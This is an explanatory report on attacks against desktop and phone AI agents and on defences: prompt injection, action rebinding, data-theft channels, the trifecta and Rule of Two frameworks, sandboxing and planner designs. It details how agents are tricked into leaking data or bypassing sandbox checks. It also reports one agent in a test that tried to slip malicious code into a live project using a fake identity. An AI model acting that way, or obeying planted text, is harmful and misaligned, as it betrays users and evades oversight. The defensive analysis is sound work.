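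A malicious app can also exploit the way an agent receives its screenshots and sends its commands. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested seven such attacks on five open-source agents that control a phone from a connected computer. They ran each attack 20 times per agent. The permissions required ranged from none to the accessibility service:

- With permission to draw over other apps, the malicious app displayed text too faint for a person to notice. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness.
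- With the accessibility service, it detected when WeChat opened and covered it with a fake login screen. All five agents entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials.
- With no permissions, it intercepted text that three of the agents were typing, because they sent the text through a channel open to other apps. This also worked every time.

The faint-text test used the phrase "This is a line of text", so it measured only whether a model could read the words, not how often an agent would obey a hidden command. In another test, planted text passed through four of the agents and ran a command on the connected computer, outside the phone's sandbox. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping screenshots in memory and securing the channels that carry commands. That would fix several of these flaws, but it wouldn't stop an agent from typing a password into a convincing fake.

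### How newer models fare

Resistance to planted instructions varies greatly between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in tests based on legal work, attacks succeeded 66.2 percent of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.1 percent against GPT-5.4 and 56.3 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. The open model OSS-120B had a lower rate than the GPT models, 30.9 percent, because it could handle less text and missed some of the planted instructions, so a low rate does not always mean that a model is resistant.

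An attack's success also depends on where the agent encounters the instruction. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while those in email succeeded only 2 to 20 percent of the time. A user who judged an agent's safety by how it handled email could badly underestimate the risk in a chat app. Averages hide such differences, including the one in *INFUSE* (2026), where attacks compromised 19.6 percent of runs across 19 models.

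Later models are not always safer. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as controllers of a robot arm. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and the output of device software succeeded in 82 to 91 percent of cases. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased the overall attack success rate from 72.2 to 94.3 percent. Controlling a robot arm is quite different from using a mail program, so these rates may not apply to desktop agents.

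Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. This is good evidence of progress against planted instructions but little evidence of progress against action rebinding, because a model that is better at rejecting instructions would still tap the wrong app. A model that responds faster would give the attacker less time.

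### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a set of JavaScript build tools, on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Installing one ran malware that gathered passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

The malware also checked whether the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q were installed. It started any it found with their permission prompts turned off and instructed them to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets. Because the malware could give these tools commands just as the user would, it did not have to hide instructions in an email or on a web page.

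This real attack provides only limited evidence about app isolation, because the malware ran under the developer's account and could usually have searched the same files itself. The AI tools saved the attackers from writing a detailed search program, but probably gave them little access they didn't already have. The tools were also coding assistants, so the attack did not involve an agent clicking through other apps. On a system that isolates programs more strictly, malware could gain more by using an agent that has permissions the malware lacks.

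### How much access the attacker needs

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates controlled demonstrations from confirmed incidents and warns against assuming that a success rate from one experiment will hold in another. By that distinction, the Nx compromise is a confirmed incident, while the attacks on phone and desktop agents are demonstrations, which show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen to users.

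The attacks also differ in how much the agent adds to what the attacker could already do:

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | The ability to send or publish something the agent will read | Access to the user's apps and accounts |
| Action rebinding on Android | An installed app with no dangerous permissions | Use of other apps and their permissions |
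| Hidden window on a desktop | A program running under the user's account | Little on X11, potentially more on Wayland |
| Swapped buttons | Control of the agent's software | Mainly a disguise |
| Nx malware | A program running under the user's account | A ready-made way to search for secrets |

Planted text and action rebinding are the most serious attacks for app isolation because, in both, the agent acts for the attacker across a boundary that the operating system stops the attacker from crossing directly. Planted text is also the easiest to deliver, since the victim doesn't have to install anything. Most of the attacks in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also require no inside access to the model.

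### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can easily send more messages. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that persistence and scale make planted instructions more dangerous than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent, the lowest rate for email in *LivePI*, 50 attempts would give the attacker about a 64 percent chance. At 20 percent, ten attempts would give about an 89 percent chance.

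Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that rejects a message once may reject it every time. But an attacker can change the wording, and the experiments by Jin and colleagues show how much that can help. The user or a mail filter might also detect a series of strange messages and stop the attack early.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can send one message to many people. If 10,000 people's agents read the message and 2 percent obey it, the attacker can expect to succeed against 200 of them, whether or not the attempts are independent. The damage depends on what each of those agents can do.

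## Confused deputy and lethal trifecta compared

The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach. Hardy's confused deputy and the lethal trifecta are two ways to assess that damage in advance. The trifecta is much easier to apply, but it covers only data theft.

### Willison's three elements

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines:

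- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images from an attacker that can reach the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

The theft needs all three elements. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't instruct the agent, and without a way to send data out the agent can't pass it to the attacker. Willison therefore argues that removing any one element prevents the theft, and that nothing else does so reliably. He considers even a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks inadequate, because a determined attacker will find one that gets through.

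An operating-system-wide agent has all three elements from the start. A mail app alone supplies them, since it stores private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail to anyone. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to another address and then delete them from the inbox. If the user keeps the agent out of the mail app, it can still send data out through any other messaging app. It can also do so through a browser, because opening a web address that contains stolen text sends that text to the attacker's server.

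Willison generally finds an agent's ability to send data out the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, considers removing it the only feasible choice there because many of the company's agents need private data such as support tickets, according to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a summary of his talk. OpenAI took the same approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make.

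Blocking outgoing communication is harder with an agent that operates a whole desktop, because the apps make the outgoing connections. The user would have to keep the agent away from every app that can send data, which would rule out many of the tasks people want it for.

### Five cases

Suppose an agent can use every app on a device and obeys a planted instruction in each of these cases:

- **Leaked message:** An email gets it to forward a password-reset message to the attacker.
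- **Unwanted payment:** A message about a parcel gets it to send $40 from the banking app.
- **Deleted folder:** A shared document gets it to delete the user's tax records.
- **Changed security setting:** A web page gets it to turn off the browser's warnings about dangerous sites.
- **Hidden channel:** The agent may send email only to the user's own inbox, but a planted instruction gets it to leak a file that way.

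| Case | Does the trifecta predict the harm? | Remedy from the trifecta | Remedy from the confused-deputy account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked message | Yes | Remove any one element | Don't let a stranger's email authorize forwarding |
| Unwanted payment | No | Only removing untrusted content would work | Allow banking only for tasks that include paying, and check the payee |
| Deleted folder | No | Only removing untrusted content would work | Give the agent only the folders it needs, read-only where possible |
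| Changed security setting | No | Only removing untrusted content would work | Keep settings out of its reach, or require an approval it can't give itself |
| Hidden channel | Yes, if someone notices the channel | Close the channel or remove another element | Limit what the mail app does with the agent's messages |

The confused-deputy account predicts all five harms, because in each case the agent uses a permission that the author of the planted text lacks. This agent also fits the trifecta, but the trifecta covers only the risk of theft. A user who blocked outgoing messages to prevent theft could still lose the tax records.

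*Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, a wiki entry, describes a cross-app attack that caused a financial loss without stealing data. A text message got Claude to create discount coupons in a Stripe account. Claude rejected the instruction when it was written plainly, but followed it when the message imitated the labels that Claude's connection to the messaging app used to show who had sent each message. The entry recommends sending those labels separately from the message text so that a sender can't forge them. This remedy follows from the confused-deputy account, which depends on knowing who made a request, but not from counting the trifecta's elements.

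Turning off browser warnings sends no data out, but it can make a later theft easier. The agent's memory creates a similar problem. *ASTELD* (2026) explains how planted text could make OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's device, alter its memory files so that the attacker's instruction survives a restart. The agent would then still have that instruction during a later task, even if the task involved only private files and trusted correspondents. Someone who counted the trifecta's elements separately for each task would miss this.

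The hidden channel comes from a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that Willison described in May 2026. The agent could email the user without approval, and its messages could include images hosted on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested the image, and that request could carry a private download link to the attacker. Someone checking for the trifecta might reasonably have assumed that the user's own inbox was not an external channel.

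Other channels have been just as easy to overlook. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own service, so researchers had the agent upload files there using an attacker's access key. Claude's web tool could not open addresses that Claude had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited this by building a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing links. Anthropic has since closed that route.

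The confused-deputy account alone wouldn't have been enough to find these channels either, because someone would still have had to trace what each program did with the agent's output.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to include changes as well as communication. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

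- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule is named after a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. That guideline lets developers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

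Meta shows three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. It could also read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent can also switch configurations partway through a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

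In *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of blog posts, Willison welcomed the inclusion of "changing state" because the trifecta had left out harmful actions. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe", although an agent without private data can still do damage by acting on a stranger's text. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B could therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in a closed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

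Ayzenberg reads the rule as covering the payment, the deleted folder and the changed setting, since all three involve sensitive systems. However, an operating-system-wide agent normally has all three properties listed in the rule, so the rule would nearly always require supervision. Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous permission request during a session with a coding agent, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, its automatic check, would have blocked 89 percent of those actions. Of the forms of supervision Meta names, "another reliable check" may therefore matter more than human approval, at least where requests are frequent.

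### Later refinements

Bullen reduced the test for harmful actions to two elements, untrusted content and the ability to take a sensitive action, and called the pair the "lethal bifecta." The wiki entry *Lethal Bifecta* explains that an attacker who wants to cause damage doesn't need the agent to read anything private first. Stripe controls outgoing traffic to prevent theft and requires human review of sensitive actions to prevent damage. Both are needed because a traffic filter wouldn't stop an agent from wiping the company's own database, and a reviewer of sensitive actions might never see a small web request that leaks a password.

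The test depends largely on what counts as sensitive. Stripe's developers label each tool an agent can use, and Bullen's rule of thumb is that changes to live systems and messages to other people are sensitive. An agent that works through the screen has no such list of tools. It has a general ability to click, which can open a menu or empty a folder.

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, recommends tracing how data moves from each source to any action with consequences, including actions that do harm without stealing or altering anything. For instance, planted text could make an insurer's agent repeat a paid database lookup for every past claim, running up a bill and locking out legitimate users. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers label content as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential tools while untrusted content is present. Blue41 points out that the framework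 can enforce only the labels that developers thought to provide.

Better models might reduce the need for all these tests. Anthropic's August article also reported that none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three of its models with auto mode on. An employee joked that the title should have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

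Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked Claude Code into unpacking an archive and running code that loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard Python module. The model never followed a malicious instruction from the website, so Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack".

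Action rebinding, an attack that switches apps just before an agent taps, works without a planted instruction. It fits the informal idea of a confused deputy, because the agent uses its permissions on behalf of an app that lacks them. It fits the formal definition less well, because the malicious app never sends the agent anything resembling a request.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to misuse it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the tax records, mistaking them for duplicates. The trifecta doesn't apply because no stranger's text influenced the agent. Nor is the agent a confused deputy in the usual sense, because it used the user's authority on the user's behalf. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that its rule does not address.

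Some cases are more troubling than a simple mistake. In July 2026, agents being tested on hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute found 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 apparently mistook an open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse it.

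These attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how often everyday assistants would behave this way. But no outsider had given the agents the plan. Cutting off their internet access would have prevented the attacks, but keeping private data away from them would not have.

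Stray instructions can also come from the model itself. OpenAI reported in September that a model in training, while summarizing its own work, had added a note to itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behavior in that run. Still, someone listing an agent's sources of untrusted content would probably omit the agent's own notes.

Gallo's alternative definition, which counts only the privileges that a request carries, does cover some mistakes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) takes a similar approach by treating every action an agent proposes as untrusted. Its protections apply whether the action results from an attack, a model failure or ordinary work on a task. They would stop the disk-cleaning agent from opening the banking app, but not from deleting the wrong folder if the task allowed it to delete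 files there.

### Which framing for which decision

The trifecta works best for deciding which apps and data to give an agent before it starts. Course slides from UT Austin advise counting the elements before each run and, if the task requires one of them, removing another. A user who approves apps individually can do this. For example, an agent that sorts holiday photos needs the photo library and perhaps the file manager. Leaving out mail, chat and the browser removes the obvious ways to send the photos to a stranger, as long as no folder is shared online.

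Software can make the same check automatically. In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to read a company's database loses permission to send external email or make web requests. That protects the data from theft, but an agent that also had permission to change the database might still damage it.

The Rule of Two is more useful than the lethal trifecta for deciding whether an agent may run unattended, because it also covers what the agent can change. The rule requires a broad reading of "sensitive systems", which should include anything the agent can write to its own memory.

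The confused-deputy account is better suited to people who design agents, apps and operating systems, because they have to decide what authority each task needs and what an app should verify before it acts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies this reasoning in telling companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and that they must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Using the account takes more work than checking for the trifecta's three elements, because someone has to establish who asked for each action and what that person was entitled to. But it can lead to stronger designs, such as *L3M* (2026), in which the model that reads an untrusted page has no authority to misuse.

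*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) combines the two framings. It argues that a planted instruction can cause real harm only by moving private data to an unauthorized destination or by triggering a capability the agent was not given. That claim leaves out harm within the agent's permitted authority, such as paying a false delivery bill when the task includes paying. For actions the task allows, the user also has to decide how much to risk, and can, for instance, set a spending limit or back up a folder before the agent deletes files.

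## Separate accounts, sessions and virtual machines for agents

An agent that runs under its user's account starts with all of that user's authority, and limiting it means removing permissions one at a time. An agent set up as a separate principal starts with very little authority and receives only what someone chooses to share. On Windows, an agent can have its own account, and Microsoft says that users can share files with it as they would with a family member or coworker on the same PC.

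A separate account is one of several possible boundaries. From weakest to strongest, they typically share the following with the user:

| Boundary | Files | Screen and clipboard | Logins | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Those a policy lists | Blocked by default, otherwise the user's | None unless the developer passes them in | Blocked by default |
| Separate account and session | Shared folders, plus those open to every account | Its own | None until someone signs in | The computer's connection, unless a policy limits it |
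| Small virtual machine | Chosen folders, or copies of them | Usually no desktop | None until someone adds them | Blocked by default |
| Full or cloud virtual machine | Folders or online storage that someone connects | Its own | The agent's own, or any entered there | Whatever its operator allows |

### Restricted processes

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is open-source software that runs an agent, or only the code it generates, inside one of these boundaries. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and version 1.0 on October 7. The developer lists the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC enforces the list from outside the container, so the agent can't add to it.

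In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's files but only to read the production server's configuration. If the agent tries to edit the configuration to finish faster, the edit fails.

On Windows, MXC uses a process container by default. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview. In the version based on the older app container, MXC starts a program as follows:

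1. It gives the container its own identity. File permissions and firewall rules can then apply to that container alone.
2. It creates the program in a suspended state with a fresh set of environment variables. The program therefore doesn't inherit any access keys stored in the variables of the program that launched it.
3. It places the program in a job object, the Windows feature that Hewlett-Packard researchers tried against shatter attacks in 2005. Depending on the policy, the job can block the clipboard, access to other programs' windows and, on newer versions of Windows, synthetic input.
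4. It lets the program run.

A script can run under these limits, but an operating-system-wide agent can't, because it has to see and click other apps. If the developer lifts the limits on the screen and input, the agent can again use the permissions of the apps it operates. Developers therefore tend to contain the code an agent runs but not the agent itself. In Microsoft's description of a typical coding agent, the agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers.

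A process container uses few resources and starts quickly, but someone has to write a policy that is strict enough to give protection without blocking legitimate work. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) recommends starting with an audit mode that records which resources the agent tries to use. This mode effectively turns the sandbox off, so an agent that read mail from strangers during the trial would be unprotected.

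An attacker could escape from a process container by exploiting a flaw in the Windows kernel, which the container shares with the user's other programs. MXC can block a contained program's access to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, which leaves less kernel code exposed to attack. In June, a program could bypass some network limits without escaping the container. When MXC filtered traffic through a proxy, the program could avoid the filter by opening a connection directly.

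During the preview, Microsoft warned that some policies were too permissive and that developers shouldn't yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) cautions that general availability is not a security certification either, and that the limits MXC can enforce still vary by operating system and container type.

### An account and a session for the agent

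Windows stores much of a user's personal data under their account, including app settings and secrets encrypted for that user. An agent with a different account can't read these by default. A separate session also gives the agent its own desktop, clipboard and input, so it can't take a screenshot of the user's windows or click in them. Window privilege isolation doesn't provide this protection, because it lets ordinary apps send input to each other.

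Microsoft's agent workspace gives an agent both a separate account and a separate session. Microsoft began previewing it in late 2025 for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in apps. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Turning it on enables it for every user of the PC.

An agent in a workspace can request read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In the first preview, turning on the feature made all six available. Since December 2025, preview builds have asked for consent for each agent, and the user can allow access always, every time on request, or never. The choice covers the six folders as a group, so it is a poor fit for a task that needs only one project folder. The user could instead share that folder with the agent's account.

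The agent can also open folders available to every account on the computer and apps installed for all users. It doesn't have access to apps that the user installed only for themselves. To limit the agent's choice of apps further, an administrator can install an app for particular users or specifically for agents.

Preview builds also put connectors in the workspace by default. Connectors are programs that let an agent use an app or system tool without clicking in its windows. According to Microsoft, a contained connector runs in a separate session under an agent account and has no direct access to the user's files unless the user grants it. If connectors ran in the user's session instead, an agent confined to a workspace could use one as a confused deputy.

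Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks, and that its memory and processor use depends on what the agent is doing. In the early preview, PCs wouldn't go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and a user who tried to shut down could see a warning that someone else was still using the computer.

A larger drawback is that the agent's account starts without the user's logins. If the agent needs the user's email, someone has to sign in to the mail account again inside the agent's session. Android's virtual display avoids this because it gives the agent a separate screen but runs the user's own apps, which are already logged in.

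MXC can also run programs in separate sessions. Holmwood found that the preview had Windows create a new account, shared chosen folders with it, started a session, ran a program there and then removed the account. Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which can run a program in the background but don't give an agent a desktop to click in. It said further capabilities would come in later releases but gave no dates. By late October, Spcnet.it listed session containers among the options on Windows 11 and marked only the small virtual machines as experimental. An agent that needs to operate apps on a desktop would still need something like agent workspace.

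An attacker who controlled an agent in its own account would normally need to exploit a flaw in Windows to take over the user's account or gain administrator rights. Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognized security boundaries that the company will defend, so it should treat a way across them as a vulnerability to fix.

Careless sharing could expose files even without such a flaw. In the June version of MXC, sharing a folder with a session also shared everything below it, so sharing the whole C: drive would have exposed nearly all the computer's files. MXC discarded requests for drives and important system folders, but it recognized them by name. According to comments in the code, someone could get around the check by using a folder's old short name, such as `PROGRA~1` for Program Files.

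Even a folder shared on purpose can undermine an agent's isolation. Suppose a planted instruction misleads an agent that has write access to the user's Desktop folder. The agent could replace the browser shortcut with one that starts an attacker's program. When the user clicks the shortcut, the program runs in the user's own account. Read-only access would prevent this, but the agent couldn't save its work there.

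### Virtual machines

Each virtual machine runs its own operating system. To escape the virtual machine, an attacker who has taken over the agent and that operating system must still break either the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) or the programs that pass files and network traffic in and out. Microsoft cites language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason to offer this stronger boundary.

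A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that runs only a minimal system, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a full one. Holmwood describes two kinds in MXC. NanVix works on copies of the chosen files and copies the changes back only if the program finishes without crashing or running out of time. Hyperlight runs Python code and returns to a saved state before each run, so malicious code in one run can't leave anything behind in the machine for the next. Both are meant for running code and don't provide the desktop and apps that a screen-operating agent needs.

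A full virtual machine can run ordinary apps. MXC can use Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows. In June, however, it reused the same copy for several runs, so changes made by one script could affect the next. As with a separate account, the user has to supply any files and logins the agent needs.

A virtual machine in the cloud runs on a different computer. In *Unlocking Secure Agentic Productivity with Windows 365 for Agents*, Mukherjee (2026) explains that a company might want to give an agent a whole cloud PC because agents need to use business applications on screen, not only through programming interfaces. Microsoft (2026) made this service, Windows 365 for Agents, generally available in the first week of June.

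An agent borrows a cloud PC from a pool and signs in under its own account in Entra. A person can watch the agent work or share control. After the session, the service resets the PC for the next agent, and it replaces any PC that fails a health check. Microsoft says pooling makes it economical to provide PCs on demand. A company still has to run the pool, decide what each agent may use and put the necessary files online.

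If an attacker takes over the agent, any damage to the machine itself stays on a disposable PC rather than the user's laptop. An attacker who broke out of the virtual machine would end up in Microsoft's data center. But the agent's account can still open any company mail and documents it has permission to use, and resetting the PC doesn't recall messages the agent has already sent.

### Claude Cowork

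Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine for some of its work and the user's real desktop for the rest. Pluto Security examined the Mac version's logs, program code and disk image, and found that Cowork ran code in a Linux virtual machine with four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image. The user approved each folder before it appeared in the virtual machine. Direct internet connections from the machine failed, and a proxy on the Mac checked requests against a list of approved sites.

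Anthropic relied on the virtual machine's outer boundary. The main background program inside ran as root, Linux's administrator account, and the machine had no firewall rules of its own. This design is reasonable if the boundary holds, because the machine contains little besides the agent and the folders the user has shared.

Claude's computer-use feature works outside the virtual machine, on the user's own desktop. An optional extension also lets Claude control the user's Chrome browser, where it has the user's cookies and logged-in accounts. The extension puts Claude's tabs in a separate group, which helps the user see what Claude is doing, but those tabs share a browser profile with the user's other tabs.

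Anthropic could run a separate browser inside the virtual machine. That would be safer, but the browser would start without the user's logins and could open only approved sites. It couldn't check an order in the user's shopping account, for example, without a new login. The features that make Claude more useful on the desktop need to run outside the virtual machine.

The same agent works on both sides of the boundary, so it can carry information across. Suppose a user shares a folder of contracts with the virtual machine and also lets Claude use Chrome. Code in the virtual machine extracts the text of a contract and returns it to the model. Claude then opens a web page where someone has planted an instruction to paste that text into a form. The virtual machine's list of approved sites doesn't stop this, because the form is in the user's browser. An instruction planted on a web page can also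 lead Claude to run code in the virtual machine that changes the contracts.

Keeping the whole agent inside wouldn't prevent every leak either, as the earlier file-upload attack through an approved site showed.

Separation also takes up the user's attention. Cowork asked Pluto Security's researchers to approve folder access five times in one session. Users can start tasks from a phone, where a request shows the folder's name but little about what Claude plans to do with it. Someone who approves these requests out of habit may give the agent most of the files that the virtual machine was supposed to keep from it.

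### Documents and mail in one session

Suppose a user wants an agent to file the invoices that arrive by email. The user runs the agent in its own Windows session, shares the Documents folder with it and signs in to the mail account there. Meanwhile, a password manager is open on the user's own desktop. One email contains a planted instruction to send back last year's tax return and then delete the file. If the agent complies, it does the following:

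1. It finds the tax return in Documents, which its account may read.
2. It attaches the file to a reply, and the mail program sends the reply under the user's login.
3. It deletes the original, because its account may also change files in Documents.

The separate session still protects the rest of the computer, since the agent can't read the password manager on the user's screen or click in the user's banking app. If Windows logs the deletion, the entry will show the agent's account. Microsoft (2025) says administrators can use event logs to follow what agents do under these accounts.

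The mail provider still can't tell from its records whether the user or the agent sent the tax return, because a local account doesn't identify the agent to an online service. The agent would need its own account with the service, like the one it uses on a company's cloud PCs. Microsoft plans to use Entra to distinguish agents from people on Windows 11 as well, but in late November 2026 it still described this as a future feature.

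All three steps happen inside the session, so the agent is still a confused deputy, though it has less authority to misuse. Moving the agent to a virtual machine or a cloud PC wouldn't stop the leak, because the user would have to provide the same documents and mail login there.

CodeReport Global makes a similar point about MXC. A sandbox can restrict the files and network addresses a program uses, but it can't control what a logged-in account is allowed to change on a remote service. A network rule that lets the agent reach the mail server allows the harmful reply as well as the useful ones.

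In general, separation protects what the user didn't delegate. An agent that can use 40 apps on the user's desktop creates as many as 1,560 one-way flows between them. An agent limited to Documents and mail creates only two, but both can do harm. Information can go from Documents to mail and leak the tax return, and instructions can go from mail to Documents and cause the file to be deleted.

### How much the user has delegated

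Users can easily underestimate what they have delegated, because an agent's authority extends beyond its permissions. The user in the example gave the agent access to one mail account, but many online services let people reset a password through an emailed link. An attacker could request a reset for the user's shopping account and use a planted instruction to make the agent forward the link. The attacker could then get into the shopping account, even though the agent never had access to it.

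If a shared folder contains a list of passwords, the agent also gains access to those accounts, unless they require a second form of identification. A thorough check of what an agent can reach therefore has to include any further access that each shared item could provide.

Separation is most useful when a task needs little from the user's existing apps and accounts. An agent that converts a folder of photos to another format can work in a virtual machine with copies of the photos and no network access. Even if a photo contained a planted instruction, the worst result would be some damaged copies. An agent that manages someone's mail is much harder to separate, because it has to read the messages and send replies.

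In the invoice example, the user could reduce the risk by giving the agent its own email address, forwarding only invoices to it, and replacing its access to Documents with access to a single Invoices folder. An attacker who planted an instruction could then no longer reach the tax return or the password-reset links in the user's main mailbox. The mail provider's records would also show which messages the agent had sent. But if an invoice looked wrong, the agent couldn't compare it with earlier correspondence unless the user forwarded that too.

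## Limiting an agent's authority to the task

A separate account can keep an agent away from most of a user's files, but some tasks need the same apps that an attacker wants to misuse. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the invoice in my mail." The inbox contains a $180 bill from the user's electrician and two emails from an attacker. One tells the agent to forward the user's tax return, and the other is a copy of the electrician's bill with the attacker's account number. The agent has to read mail from strangers and then use the banking app, so the task is impossible if either app is blocked.

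Researchers and operating-system developers are working on limits that apply within such a task. An agent can write its plan before it reads any mail, or a separate program can check each action against rules. The system can also track where data came from, or have the agent call named functions instead of clicking.

### Planning before looking

An agent normally looks at the screen before every step, so any text there can change its next action. A 2025 design called CaMeL prevents this with two models. One writes the whole plan from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted content but cannot add steps. CaMeL was built for agents that call a fixed set of text-based tools. It seemed a poor fit for a desktop, where a planner that can't see the screen can't locate buttons or detect a pop-up blocking the way.

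In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design by having the planner prepare for many things the screen might show. For the invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner receives only the user's request. It writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a sign-in page or a pop-up that covers the inbox.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program and opens the mail app. A perception model describes the screen.
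3. Another model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "Is the inbox visible?", and answers true or false. The interpreter follows the matching branch.
4. The perception model finds the invoice and returns the account number and the amount. The interpreter stores them without showing them to the planner.
5. The interpreter opens the banking app, gets the position of each field from the perception model, enters the stored values and presses Pay.

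The email about the tax return can't succeed here, because the plan has no step that forwards a file and the perception model can't add one. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

The desktop plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with text-based tools. About half of each desktop plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

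Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation. With the separation, the agent completed 62 of them (57 percent) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 percent) on a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to the invoice, because a failed attempt might already have sent money.

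They also report a 19 percent improvement for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, but the model had three attempts at each task. On a single attempt, it completed 51 of 339 tasks with the separation and 60 without it.

Results depended mostly on the planner. Three models for operating the screen finished within 3.3 percentage points of one another, but results varied much more between planners in a 17-task comparison. GPT-5 did best, completing 12 of the 17 tasks. Newer models have since replaced all the planners tested, so the design would probably do better now. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on Fides, a similar design that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

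This approach doesn't suit tasks whose steps are in the untrusted content. If the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in the electrician's email, the planner could not have written the steps without reading the email.

### Steering the agent within its plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which branch the interpreter follows or what values it uses. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Plans for web tasks routinely include a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The perception model mistook it for a real one, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site.

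They then tried two defenses. One compared the perception model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught the fake notice in simple banners, which appeared in a frame labeled "Advertisement", but failed with a more flexible type that let the attacker replace the label. The other defense had a second model check the answer, but it had trouble blocking fake notices without also blocking harmless pages. The researchers also got a false answer past both the perception model and the checker by slightly changing an advertisement's pixels.

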